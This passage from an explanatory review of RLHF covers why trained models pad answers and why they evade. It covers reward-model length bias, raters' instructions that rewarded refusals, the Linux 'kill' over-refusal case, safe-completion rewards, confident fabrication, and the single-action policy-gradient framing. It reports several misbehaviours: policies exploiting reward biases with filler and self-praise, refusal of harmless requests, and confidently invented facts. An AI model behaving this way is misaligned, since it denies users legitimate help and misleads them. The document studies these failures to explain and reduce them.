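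| Dataset | Ordinary: accuracy | Ordinary: correlation with length | Balanced: accuracy | Balanced: correlation with length | Extra pairs: accuracy | Extra pairs: correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 | 62.5% | 0.35 |
| Stack | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 | 72.6% | 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 | 80% | 0.43 |

Balancing the preference data by length removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT, but the reward model was then barely more accurate than chance. Some of that drop in accuracy may come from having fewer comparisons to learn from. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, even though length no longer predicted the choices in the data.

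The best result came from Stack. A policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before this training, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. None of the changes to PPO had produced answers shorter than the starting point. The extra pairs had less consistent effects. On WebGPT, they roughly halved the correlation and shortened the policy's answers from 230 tokens to 139, but length didn't change on Stack and grew from 94 to 112 tokens on RLCD.

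Another experiment, in the paper's appendix, may be the best evidence that PPO does not by itself lengthen answers. The researchers trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons of which response is less harmful. The model's scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO against it did not make answers longer. They note that a short response, such as declining to answer, is often harmless.

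### How a reward model comes to favour length

The imbalance in the data was mild. Always picking the longer answer would match the recorded choice in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. *RRM* (2024) found a similar figure, about 60%, in other training data. It may seem odd that so slight a tendency leads to a correlation of 0.72, but the two numbers measure different things. Suppose that a reward model computes

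$$r = a\,\ell + b\,q$$

where *ℓ* is the length of a response and *q* is whatever the model can detect of its quality. If both are in units of their own standard deviation and are unrelated to each other, the correlation between reward and length is

$$\mathrm{corr}(r,\ell) = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

When the model detects nothing about quality, *b* is zero and the correlation is 1, even if *a* is tiny. A correlation of 0.72 means that *a* and *b* are about equal, so length carries as much weight as everything else the model has learned. A strong correlation can therefore come from a weak preference for length if the model also judges quality poorly. Reinforcement learning under a weak KL penalty can then turn even a small reward advantage for longer answers into consistently longer answers.

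Singhal and colleagues found signs of this weakness by tracking the reward models during training. They trained each model for five passes over its data and recorded the margin by which it scored the preferred answer above the rejected one in every pair. For most pairs the margin stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them. They then grouped the pairs by margin and checked how often the longer answer was preferred. The preferred answer was usually longer in pairs the model ranked correctly by a wide margin, and usually shorter in pairs it ranked incorrectly by a wide margin. The model's strong predictions therefore followed length in both cases, most clearly on WebGPT, the dataset with the smallest gain within length bands.

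The researchers conclude that reward models may rely too heavily on a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer wins. Their direct test only partly supports this, and removing the easy pairs did not lead the reward model to learn anything better. When they trained on the harder half of the pairs, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, with a large loss of accuracy, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT.

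### Limits of the 2023 evidence

The win rates depend on simulated raters built from three OpenAI models of the time. If those models favoured long answers, they would inflate the win rate of a policy rewarded for length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) recounts later evidence of this bias. Correcting AlpacaEval, a test with an AI judge, for length raised its agreement with a ranking based on people's votes from 0.94 to 0.98. The bias varies between judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini favours longer responses 11.3 percentage points more than people do, while Qwen2.5-7B favours them 1.9 points less. Singhal and colleagues acknowledged the risk and put more weight on their other measures. The gain within length bands is measured without these judges. The judges also cannot simply have picked the longer answer, because choosing the longest of eight answers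 would then have done better.

All the policies started from models with 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate, but this is a limited test of the effect of scale. The basic correlation between length and reward is not specific to one group's set-up, however. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), published the same month, scored 4,000 responses with a reward model fitted to Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also found that longer responses tended to score higher.

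DPO is a problem for the simplest form of this view because DPO has no separate reward model. Singhal and colleagues found that it still lengthened answers, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT and from 203 to 248 on Stack. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) studied the same problem in more depth. The view still holds if "the learned reward" means whatever a model infers from the comparisons, including the reward implied by DPO's own probabilities. In that case, a developer who only replaces the reward model with DPO should expect the padding to continue.

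Not every increase in length comes from a learned reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, attribute the growth under RLHF to biased reward models, but they also describe growth under checkable rewards, where models write longer and longer reasoning for small improvements in their chance of a correct answer. The way an algorithm averages its loss over tokens can also lengthen responses.

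### Newer reward models

Developers have since tried to train reward models that ignore length, often by selecting the comparisons more carefully. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether this worked. They compared a DeBERTa-based reward model from 2023 with four recent ones, including the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2.

The test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, because a solution can grow longer without becoming less correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times. The researchers took one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words, and had the same model lengthen the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

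They then tried to remove the bias from the reward models' internal representations. Before giving its score, a reward model represents the response as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers averaged *h* over the verbose solutions, subtracted the average over the concise ones, and scaled the difference to length one. The result is a direction *p* that separates verbose from concise. They then removed each response's component along it:

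$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

If the reward is a weighted sum of these numbers with weights *w*, the operation changes it by −(*p*·*h*)(*w*·*p*) without any retraining. The size of the change depends on how verbose the response is and how much weight the reward model gives to verbosity. If the reward model penalises verbosity, *w*·*p* is negative, so the same operation raises the scores of verbose responses.

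The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Concise, direction removed | Verbose, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
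| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

The older model strongly favored verbose solutions, and once length was removed as a factor, its scores did not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. All four newer models favored short solutions, often scoring a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues think the newer models' developers overcorrected when they selected data to discourage verbosity. Alternatively, the rewriting may have introduced clumsy passages or mistakes, which a good reward model should score lower. The success of the correction doesn't show which explanation is right, because the direction captures any difference between the rewrites and the originals.

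The preference for shorter solutions almost disappears among solutions of ordinary length. In a separate test, each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to the same problem, none of them deliberately padded. The correlation between reward and length was between −0.02 and 0.03 for the four newer models, compared with 0.30 for DeBERTa. On open-ended prompts from AlpacaEval, three of the newer models slightly favoured longer responses, with correlations of 0.07 to 0.13, and one slightly favoured shorter ones. So the same reward model can penalise padding in arithmetic and mildly reward length in general conversation, where a developer has no answer key to check whether the extra length is useful.

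Removing the length direction reduced general accuracy only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3% on RewardBench 2, averaged over the five models. In the 64-solution mathematics test, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but all of that gain came from DeBERTa. The method helps DeBERTa most, though few developers would now choose that reward model.

Tests that vary formatting as well as length find larger biases. RM-Bench presents each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, fitted a 9-billion-parameter reward model to a public set of comparisons. It picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was more elaborate, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. Training against length bias may reduce the problem but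 not eliminate it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) compared several reward models with length corrections, and the best still had a correlation of 0.468 between score and length on RM-Bench.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five more reward models on the hardest RM-Bench cases, where style points to the wrong answer, and found accuracies of 45 to 60%. The best of the five belongs to the same Skywork series as three of the models that penalised verbose mathematics. But it agreed with voters on only 23% of comparisons from a public voting site where style conflicted with the voters' choices. The researchers selected these comparisons for that conflict, so the figure is not an overall error rate, and style covers more than length. Still, a reward model that seems to have overcorrected on mathematics can rely on surface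 features elsewhere.

Policies continue to learn from such biases. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a model for creative writing against a conventional reward model and found that it began to append praise and justification of its own work. This superfluous text made up about 22% of the average response, compared with under 5% for a model trained with a different kind of reward model and a different algorithm. *CoLD* (2025) reports that reward models that score single steps in a mathematical solution can also overvalue length. Penalizing length makes responses shorter, but in an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), the policy also began to express more confidence while its answers to factual questions became less accurate.

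## The view that raters' instructions taught models to evade

Another view attributes refusals to the instructions developers give raters for comparing replies. If those instructions favor refusals, any algorithm that learns from the raters' choices will tend to produce them. A reward model's bias toward length cannot explain flat refusals, because they are usually short.

### Choosing the more harmful reply

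The best-documented case comes from Anthropic. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two sets of comparisons. For the helpfulness set, raters asked a model for help with tasks such as writing or planning, and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. For the harmlessness set, raters tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, because the researchers wanted to explore the model's weaknesses fully. The researchers mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

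For a single pair of replies, asking which is worse gives the same information as asking which is better, because the developers can reverse the label. But over a whole conversation, helpfulness conversations improved from turn to turn, while harmlessness conversations got worse. According to Bai and colleagues, the harmlessness data therefore showed what to avoid, but beyond the first turn it contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request.

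Raters also judged these replies on harm alone. "I can't answer that" does no harm, so it scored well and left little room for improvement. It was also easy to learn, since the policy only had to recognise harmful requests. The researchers had hoped for a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, a behaviour they called "hostage negotiation".

Many of Bai and colleagues' early policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as advising users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. The researchers compared the policy's rewards with those of the replies in the original comparisons. The policy's rewards had reached the top end of the range on red-teaming prompts, where users try to provoke harm, but were still ordinary on helpfulness prompts. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness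 and under-optimised for helpfulness.

Optimisation therefore played a part, but the researchers partly fixed the problem without a new algorithm, by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They also planned to have raters choose the best reply. In early trials of that instruction, however, some raters found it confusing to provoke harm while picking the least harmful reply, and they made mistakes.

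The helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained on only one set did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models handled a mixture of the two better. When the researchers raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

### Replacing the raters' judgements of harm

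Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic blamed the ratings more directly in *Constitutional AI*. They reported that the earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and, after one objectionable request, could keep evading for the rest of the conversation. They attributed this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful inputs. The raters did not have to like those replies, because the earlier instruction favored an evasive reply whenever the alternative was more harmful.

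Their remedy replaced human judgements of harm with about ten written principles, the "constitution". A model trained only to be helpful first answers a harmful request, then criticises its answer against a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. In one example, a user asks for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then revises its answer to call the hacking an invasion of privacy and advise against it. The researchers repeated the critique and revision several times and fine-tuned a model on the final answers, which were the kind of example the red-teaming data had lacked.

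The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of replies to harmful prompts, and a language model chose the reply in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both and ran reinforcement learning as before. Raters preferred the new assistant to those trained on human labels for harm, and it was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

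For this evaluation, the researchers added a sentence to the instructions telling raters to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. This reduced the credit for evasion, which they say is why the older model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness did not beat the helpfulness-only model by more on harmlessness. The training experiment is harder to interpret because it changed the judge, the standard and the example replies at once. It shows that reinforcement learning can produce an assistant that engages with harmful requests, but not how much of the improvement came from the wording of the task.

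### When refusing pays

A small invented example shows how sensible-looking rewards can produce needless refusals. Suppose that a reward model gives these scores:

| Reply | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | +2 | −1 |
| Answer | −2 | +1 |

Each score has the right sign. But suppose the policy cannot tell which kind of request it has received, and the chance that the request is harmful is *p*. Refusing has the higher average reward when

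$$2p - (1-p) \;>\; -2p + (1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

A policy trained on these scores will refuse some requests that are almost twice as likely to be harmless as harmful. Refusing scores 4 points more than answering on a harmful request and 2 points less on a harmless one, so refusing has the higher expected score when the probability that a request is harmful exceeds 2/(2 + 4), or one third. If the scores for harmful requests were +4 and −4, this threshold would drop to one fifth.

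The mix of training prompts also affects whether refusing yields more reward than answering. Suppose the policy cannot distinguish between 500 prompts, 200 of which are harmful. Then *p* is 0.4, and refusing them all yields more reward. If developers add 300 harmless prompts that look the same, *p* falls to 0.25 and answering yields more. This may be why extra helpfulness prompts reduced the problem at Anthropic, although adding prompts that look nothing like the sensitive ones would not change *p* for sensitive prompts.

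A third reply, cautious but informative, could do better than either. If it scores +1.5 on a harmful request and +0.5 on a harmless one, it has the highest average reward whenever *p* lies between one eighth and three quarters. But a reward model can score such replies reliably only if its training data include comparisons involving them.

### The Linux process

In 2023 users complained that several new chat models had had "too much RLHF". Lambert recounts that the complaints were most prominent around the release of Llama 2's chat models, and that a common test was to ask how to "kill" a Linux process, which means to stop a running program. The reply in his example is both evasive and padded. The model declines to explain how to harm Linux processes "or any other living being", then goes on for three more paragraphs, naming the kill command in a list of useful tools and warning against ending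 a process without authorisation. Claude 2.1 similarly apologised that it should not recommend "harming processes" when a user wanted to stop some Python programs.

In the invented example, either the threshold for refusing may have been too low, or the policy may have acted as if harm were far more likely than it was. Lambert's description of the refusals fits the second explanation, since he says the models gave too much weight to individual words such as "kill". If that word came up mainly in violent requests during training, the learned reward may have associated it with harm in any context. This could have happened even if no rater ever favoured refusing a question about Linux.

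Lambert nevertheless blames developers' data guidelines more than RLHF itself. He adds that the results varied around what developers had intended, and that the refusals also reflected how companies deployed the models. A company may put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation, and may use separate filters to screen requests and replies. A filter seems unlikely to have produced the four paragraphs about Linux, but a cautious system prompt could well have contributed to them.

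These explanations are compatible. Guidelines can heavily penalize answering a request that should be refused, and a model that crudely associates one word with such requests can mistake a harmless request for one of them. Lambert offers examples but no experiment, so we can't tell from his account how much each factor contributed. He says the accepted remedy is to change the training data, but warns that over-refusal can be hard to remove from a model that has already had extensive RLHF, and that developers often do better to start again from the base model.

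### The same comparisons in 2026

Anthropic's comparisons are still widely used. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, count more than 500 public reward models trained on them. They used the same data to train 54 small reward models from six base models in the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. They trained a third on the helpfulness comparisons, a third on the harmlessness comparisons, and a third on both.

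The table shows how often each group preferred the right reply. The first two rows come from XSTest, a set of prompts for detecting exaggerated caution. Random guessing would pick the right reply half the time.

| Request and right reply | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest requests that deserve an answer | 91% | 6% | 64% |
| XSTest requests that deserve a refusal | 12% | 99% | 86% |
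| Offensive requests, refusal | 19% | 99% | 87% |
| Dangerous requests, refusal | 0.2% | 96% | 42% |

This is strong evidence that the data can determine whether a reward model favours refusing. The base models and the loss were the same in each group, yet the preference for answering a harmless request fell from 91% to 6%. But the two sets of comparisons differ in their kinds of prompt as well as their instructions. Red-teamers seldom ask harmless questions, so a reward model trained only on their conversations has little chance to learn when it should favour answering.

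Reward models trained on both sets were too cautious with some requests and too permissive with others. They preferred the refusal for 36% of the XSTest requests that deserved an answer, and the harmful answer for 58% of the dangerous requests. They did much better with offensive requests. The models may have been reacting to alarming words, since offensive requests tend to be easier to recognise by their wording, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

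The researchers looked inside the reward models for the neurons that were most active on each kind of data. The helpfulness and harmlessness models had roughly half of these neurons in common, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random. With the most active tenth of neurons switched off, the harmlessness models preferred an answer to a refusal on 33% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from 6%. In the models trained on both kinds of data, switching off the common neurons lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off neurons specific to one goal lowered it by about a point at most.

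The researchers then copied the activity of the common units from each single-goal model into the mixed model. On harmlessness tasks, activity from the two single-goal models tended to change the mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions, which suggests that the two goals compete for the same units. There was almost no pattern on helpfulness tasks.

Tanwar and Atanasova did not train any policies, and their reward models are tiny by current standards. Bai and colleagues found that larger models balance the two goals better, so the interference may be milder in the reward models that large developers use.

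### Scoring the reply instead of the request

If developers reward a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse, it has to guess what the user intends. OpenAI trained o3 this way, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that its decision could depend on how a request was worded. They asked o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition in two ways. It answered the neutrally worded question in full and flatly refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

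For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the reply itself. During reinforcement learning, one reward model rates how well reply *i* follows the safety policy, *s_i*, and another rates how helpful it is, *h_i*. Both ratings run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

A reply that seriously breaks the policy gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless reply gets little. A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving reasons for a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. Before this stage, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer fully, to give general guidance without operational detail, or to refuse and point to something else.

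Suppose a flat refusal has a helpfulness of 0.1, general guidance 0.6 and a full answer 1, and the first two are always safe. If the full answer is also safe, it scores highest. If it seriously breaks the policy, it scores 0 and the guidance scores highest, with 0.6. The flat refusal never scores highest, whereas in the earlier example a refusal could score 2 points without helping anyone.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, and also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. In the experimental pair, the new training made replies safer when the user's intent was ambiguous and kept safety similar elsewhere. Among safe replies, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous requests, and by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4 on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking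 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones.

The large gain on malicious requests partly reflects the scoring scale, which gave 1 point to a flat refusal, 2 to a refusal with safety advice, and 3 to a reply with useful alternatives. The scale therefore measured the behaviour that the new training had rewarded, so the researchers also asked people who had never seen OpenAI's safety policy to compare replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

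| Model | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Experimental, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the best support from a capable model for the view that raters' instructions taught evasion. Developers kept reinforcement learning but changed what the reward measured, and replies became more helpful without becoming less safe. However, the gain was small on plainly harmless requests, where refusing is needless. Models trained with the new reward can also still evade, but more politely. When asked about the fireworks, GPT-5 declined to give the figures and added two lists of suggestions, including an offer to draft a checklist for suppliers. A licensed operator might find that useful or might consider it a lengthy evasion.

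### Written rules on refusing and hedging

Developers now publish rules that treat evasion as a fault. In its current constitution, Anthropic rejects a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt" kind of help. Askell and Carlsmith write in that document, *Claude's Constitution*, that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. They list faults such as vague answers given out of needless caution, unnecessary warnings, and refusals that cite unlikely harms. They also object to judging a request harmful by its superficial features, which was the trouble with the Linux question.

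They use the old problem of models recommending therapy as a warning about rigid rules. A model trained always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that does not serve the user, might learn more generally to put protecting itself above meeting the user's needs. In another example, a user who claims to be a nurse asks about overdoses. The model should normally answer, but be more cautious if the company deploying it has said that users may be vulnerable. In the terms of the invented example, such context changes *p*.

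OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The October 2025 version told models to follow instructions except in categories that required refusal or a safe completion, and it listed expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the damage from mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). In August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). The latest version, from October 29, 2026, is based on five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also drops much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the versions and judges them similar in philosophy and in practice.

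Rules of this kind show what developers want, and Askell and Carlsmith caution that Claude's behaviour may fall short of their rules. Such rules are also hard for graders to apply, because deciding whether a hedge is truthful or evasive requires knowing how uncertain the model ought to be.

### Raters who punish doubt

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF teaches models to sound sure whatever they know, because raters mark down replies that admit uncertainty. This is the opposite of the timidity that RLHF should produce if raters reward caution. In one of the essay's examples, a model with no access to a clock gives the time in Tokyo as 3:47 p.m., and admits only when challenged that it cannot know the time.

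DeVilling's essay contains no new measurements, and the studies it relies on support it only in part. It cites Stiennon and colleagues for the claim that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong reply over a hedged, accurate one, but that study concerned summaries of Reddit posts. In research by Ayers and colleagues (2023), evaluators preferred a chatbot's replies to doctors' replies for their quality and empathy, but, as DeVilling notes, nobody assessed accuracy separately. This shows that style can influence people's preferences, but not that people penalize doubt. Other studies in the essay record confident errors, including on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but a model might make such errors without RLHF. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF improved their large models' TruthfulQA scores. They had told raters that lying isn't helpful, although they did not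 expect RLHF to be the best way to make models honest.

Still, the same training could plausibly make a model too cautious about harm and too confident about facts. A rater can usually see that a reply is offensive or dangerous, but may not notice that a date is wrong. Suppose that a hedged reply scores 0, a confident correct one +1, and a confident wrong one −2 if the rater notices the error and +1 if not. When raters notice every error, a confident reply scores higher on average than a hedged one only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. When they notice one error in five, even a confident wrong reply averages +0.4, so hedging never gives the higher average score.

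The reward models of 2026 are consistent with this view. Those trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data nearly always preferred an answer to a refusal. On four tests in which the worse reply looks better, they picked the better reply only 21 to 41% of the time, compared with 64 to 74% for those trained on the harmlessness data. Neither group did much better than guessing on factual accuracy. A policy trained on both kinds of comparison might therefore refuse harmless requests, such as how to stop a Linux process, and also make up facts, such as the current time in Tokyo.

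The kind of prompt cannot fully explain evasion, because InstructGPT hedged on simple factual questions, and some reward models favour vague answers to ordinary requests. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came partly from their instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what the model knew. They did not test this, but it suggests that raters may reward confidence unless developers ask them to reward doubt.

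DeVilling, too, would change the instructions, so that raters penalise unjustified assertions. A model would state an answer plainly when its confidence was above 90%, qualify it at 60 to 80%, and open with its doubts below that. Raters who see only the text could not apply this rule, because a correct answer and a lucky guess may be worded identically. Developers would have to show raters the model's confidence, or check that confidence against how often the model is right.

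## The case for treating the whole response as one action

When one reward covers a whole response, padding gets as much credit as the part that answers the question. Over many samples, that credit cancels out unless the reward itself favours padding, so using a single reward does not by itself cause padding. Researchers who defend the single-action framing add that splitting a response into separate actions complicates training without adding any information.

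### Why one action might be enough

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), a study from the AI company Cohere, makes the best-known version of the argument. Raters compare finished answers and don't judge partial ones, so the reward model learns to score finished answers. PPO applies that score only at the token that ends the response, and every earlier token receives only its share of the KL penalty.

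The setting is also unusually predictable. Lambert contrasts RLHF with a thermostat, which can turn the heater on but can't control how fast the room warms. When a language model adds a token, the new context is the old text plus that token. Nothing unexpected can happen between tokens, so a model that picks them one at a time can do no better than one that picks the whole sequence at once. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this the main appeal of the single-action framing, because the learner doesn't have to explore how its environment behaves.

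Developers also leave out discounting, which in other kinds of reinforcement learning makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 1% per step, the first token of a 200-token answer would get only about 14% as much credit as the last. Lambert sees no justification for this difference when the score is for the whole response.

If the whole response is one action, RLHF consists of a prompt, one choice and one score. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) calls it a common misconception that RLHF involves anything more. Lambert and Calandra describe the action in two ways. They define each token as an action, then call the full sequence "the action" and the problem a contextual bandit. Elsewhere they say that RLHF generally treats the entire response as a single action.

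They also point to duelling bandits, a branch of bandit theory that resembles RLHF even more closely. In a duelling bandit, the learner tries two options and finds out only which one won. Yue, Broder, Kleinberg and Joachims recommended this approach in 2012 for cases where "absolute rewards have no natural scale", which is true of rewards under the Bradley-Terry model. Lambert and Calandra considered the theory promising, but most of it was purely mathematical or concerned much smaller models and tasks. They expected it to need a lot of experimentation before developers could use it.

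### Why both framings have the same gradient

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm of that probability is a sum:

$$\log \pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y_t* is token number *t*, *y*_{<*t*} is the text before it, and *T* is the number of tokens. In the single-action framing, training tries to raise the average reward, *J*. It follows the gradient, ∇*J*, which is the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters raise *J* fastest. Because ∇π equals π∇log π, the gradient is:

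$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla \pi(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

In the token-level framing, the algorithm multiplies each token's term by the return *G_t*, which is all the reward that arrives from that token onwards:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

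If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, *G_t* equals *r*(*x*, *y*) for every token. The two gradients are then identical.

The best policy is the same whether the action is a whole response or a single token. Any set of probabilities for whole responses corresponds to a set of token probabilities, so both framings allow the same policies and give them the same average reward. The KL penalty doesn't change this. A response's log(π/π_ref) is the sum of its tokens' values, so the total penalty is the same whether developers apply it token by token or all at once. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar correspondence for the objectives that algorithms use when the responses come from a slightly older version of the policy.

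*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) objects that a policy in a duelling bandit assigns probabilities to whole sentences and so does not capture how a language model writes. But the probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so treating the response as one action is consistent with writing it token by token. The paper also argues for rewards on individual tokens. The equivalence between the two views does not cover that case because it assumes a single reward at the end.

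Even with a single reward, algorithms can depart from this shared gradient in three ways:

- PPO subtracts its value function's predictions from the actual outcome, which leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but it usually also puts predictions in place of part of the outcome. This reduces noise and adds a bias wherever the predictions are wrong.
- Clipping can remove some tokens of a response from an update and keep others.
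- Some implementations average the loss over the tokens in each response, as GRPO does, which changes how much weight long and short responses get.

### Whether one reward pays for filler

Algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from the response's reward before applying the result to each token. If the average reward for the egg question is 0.4 and a padded answer earns 1, training reinforces every token in that answer with a weight of 0.6, including the opening "What a great question!"

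Suppose the compliment has no effect on the reward, so 40% of answers score 1 and the rest score 0, with or without it. Among answers that contain the compliment, 40% push it up by 0.6 and 60% push it down by 0.4. The average push is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.

The good wishes at the end are a harder case because the policy might add them only to correct answers, and then every push on them would be upward. Suppose the policy has written a correct answer that will earn 1 whatever follows, and it then adds good wishes 30% of the time and stops 70% of the time. Both choices get a push of 0.6, but their probabilities must add up to one, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. A parameter that directly sets the log-odds of adding the good wishes moves up by 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 when the policy adds them and down by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 when it stops. The average change is 0.3 × 0.42 −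 0.7 × 0.18, which is again zero.

The general reason is that the probabilities of all possible next tokens *v* add up to one, and the gradient of a constant is zero:

$$\sum_v \pi(v)\,\nabla\log\pi(v) = \sum_v \nabla\pi(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Lambert explains that the policy learns only from the covariance between the reward and the tokens' gradients, so a token becomes more likely only if choosing it tends to go with a higher reward than the alternatives. A reward that is the same for every possible next token therefore has no effect on average.

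The result changes if answers with the compliment earn even slightly more reward on average. Suppose that half the answers contain it, and that 45% of those score 1, compared with 35% of the others. The average reward is still 0.4, but the average push on the compliment is now 0.45 × 0.6 − 0.55 × 0.4, or +0.05, so training will make it more common. Treating each token as a separate action would not help, because the expected gradient is the same. This supports the view that padding comes from the learned reward, and it means developers can't expect to remove it only by changing what counts as an action.

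This argument holds only on average. In a single batch, the compliment may happen to appear in more of the good responses than the bad ones. Such accidents don't push the model in any consistent direction, but they add noise and slow down learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the single-action method as simple and scalable but notes that one reward at the end of a long response leaves it unclear which tokens were responsible. Ahmadian and colleagues think the noise matters less for language models than for agents that start from random behaviour, because a pretrained model already gives most of the probability to a few tokens at each step.

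The cancellation is also exact only if the responses come from the policy being trained. In large systems, one program generates the responses and another trains the model, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. Lambert shows that the average of the tokens' gradients is then no longer zero, which adds a drift unrelated to which tokens earned the reward. The derivation does not show whether this drift makes responses longer or shorter.

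Some apparent filler also affects the rest of the response. If an opening remark makes the policy more likely to produce a correct answer, training will rightly reinforce the remark.

### REINFORCE and RLOO

The simplest algorithm for the single-action framing is REINFORCE, which dates from 1992. It multiplies the gradient of the response's log-probability by the reward minus a baseline:

$$\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

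Here *R* is the reward after the KL penalty. Ahmadian and colleagues used the running average of all rewards so far as the baseline *b*. They also tested REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), in which the policy writes *k* responses to the same prompt and the baseline for each response is the average reward of the others:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R(x,y_j)$$

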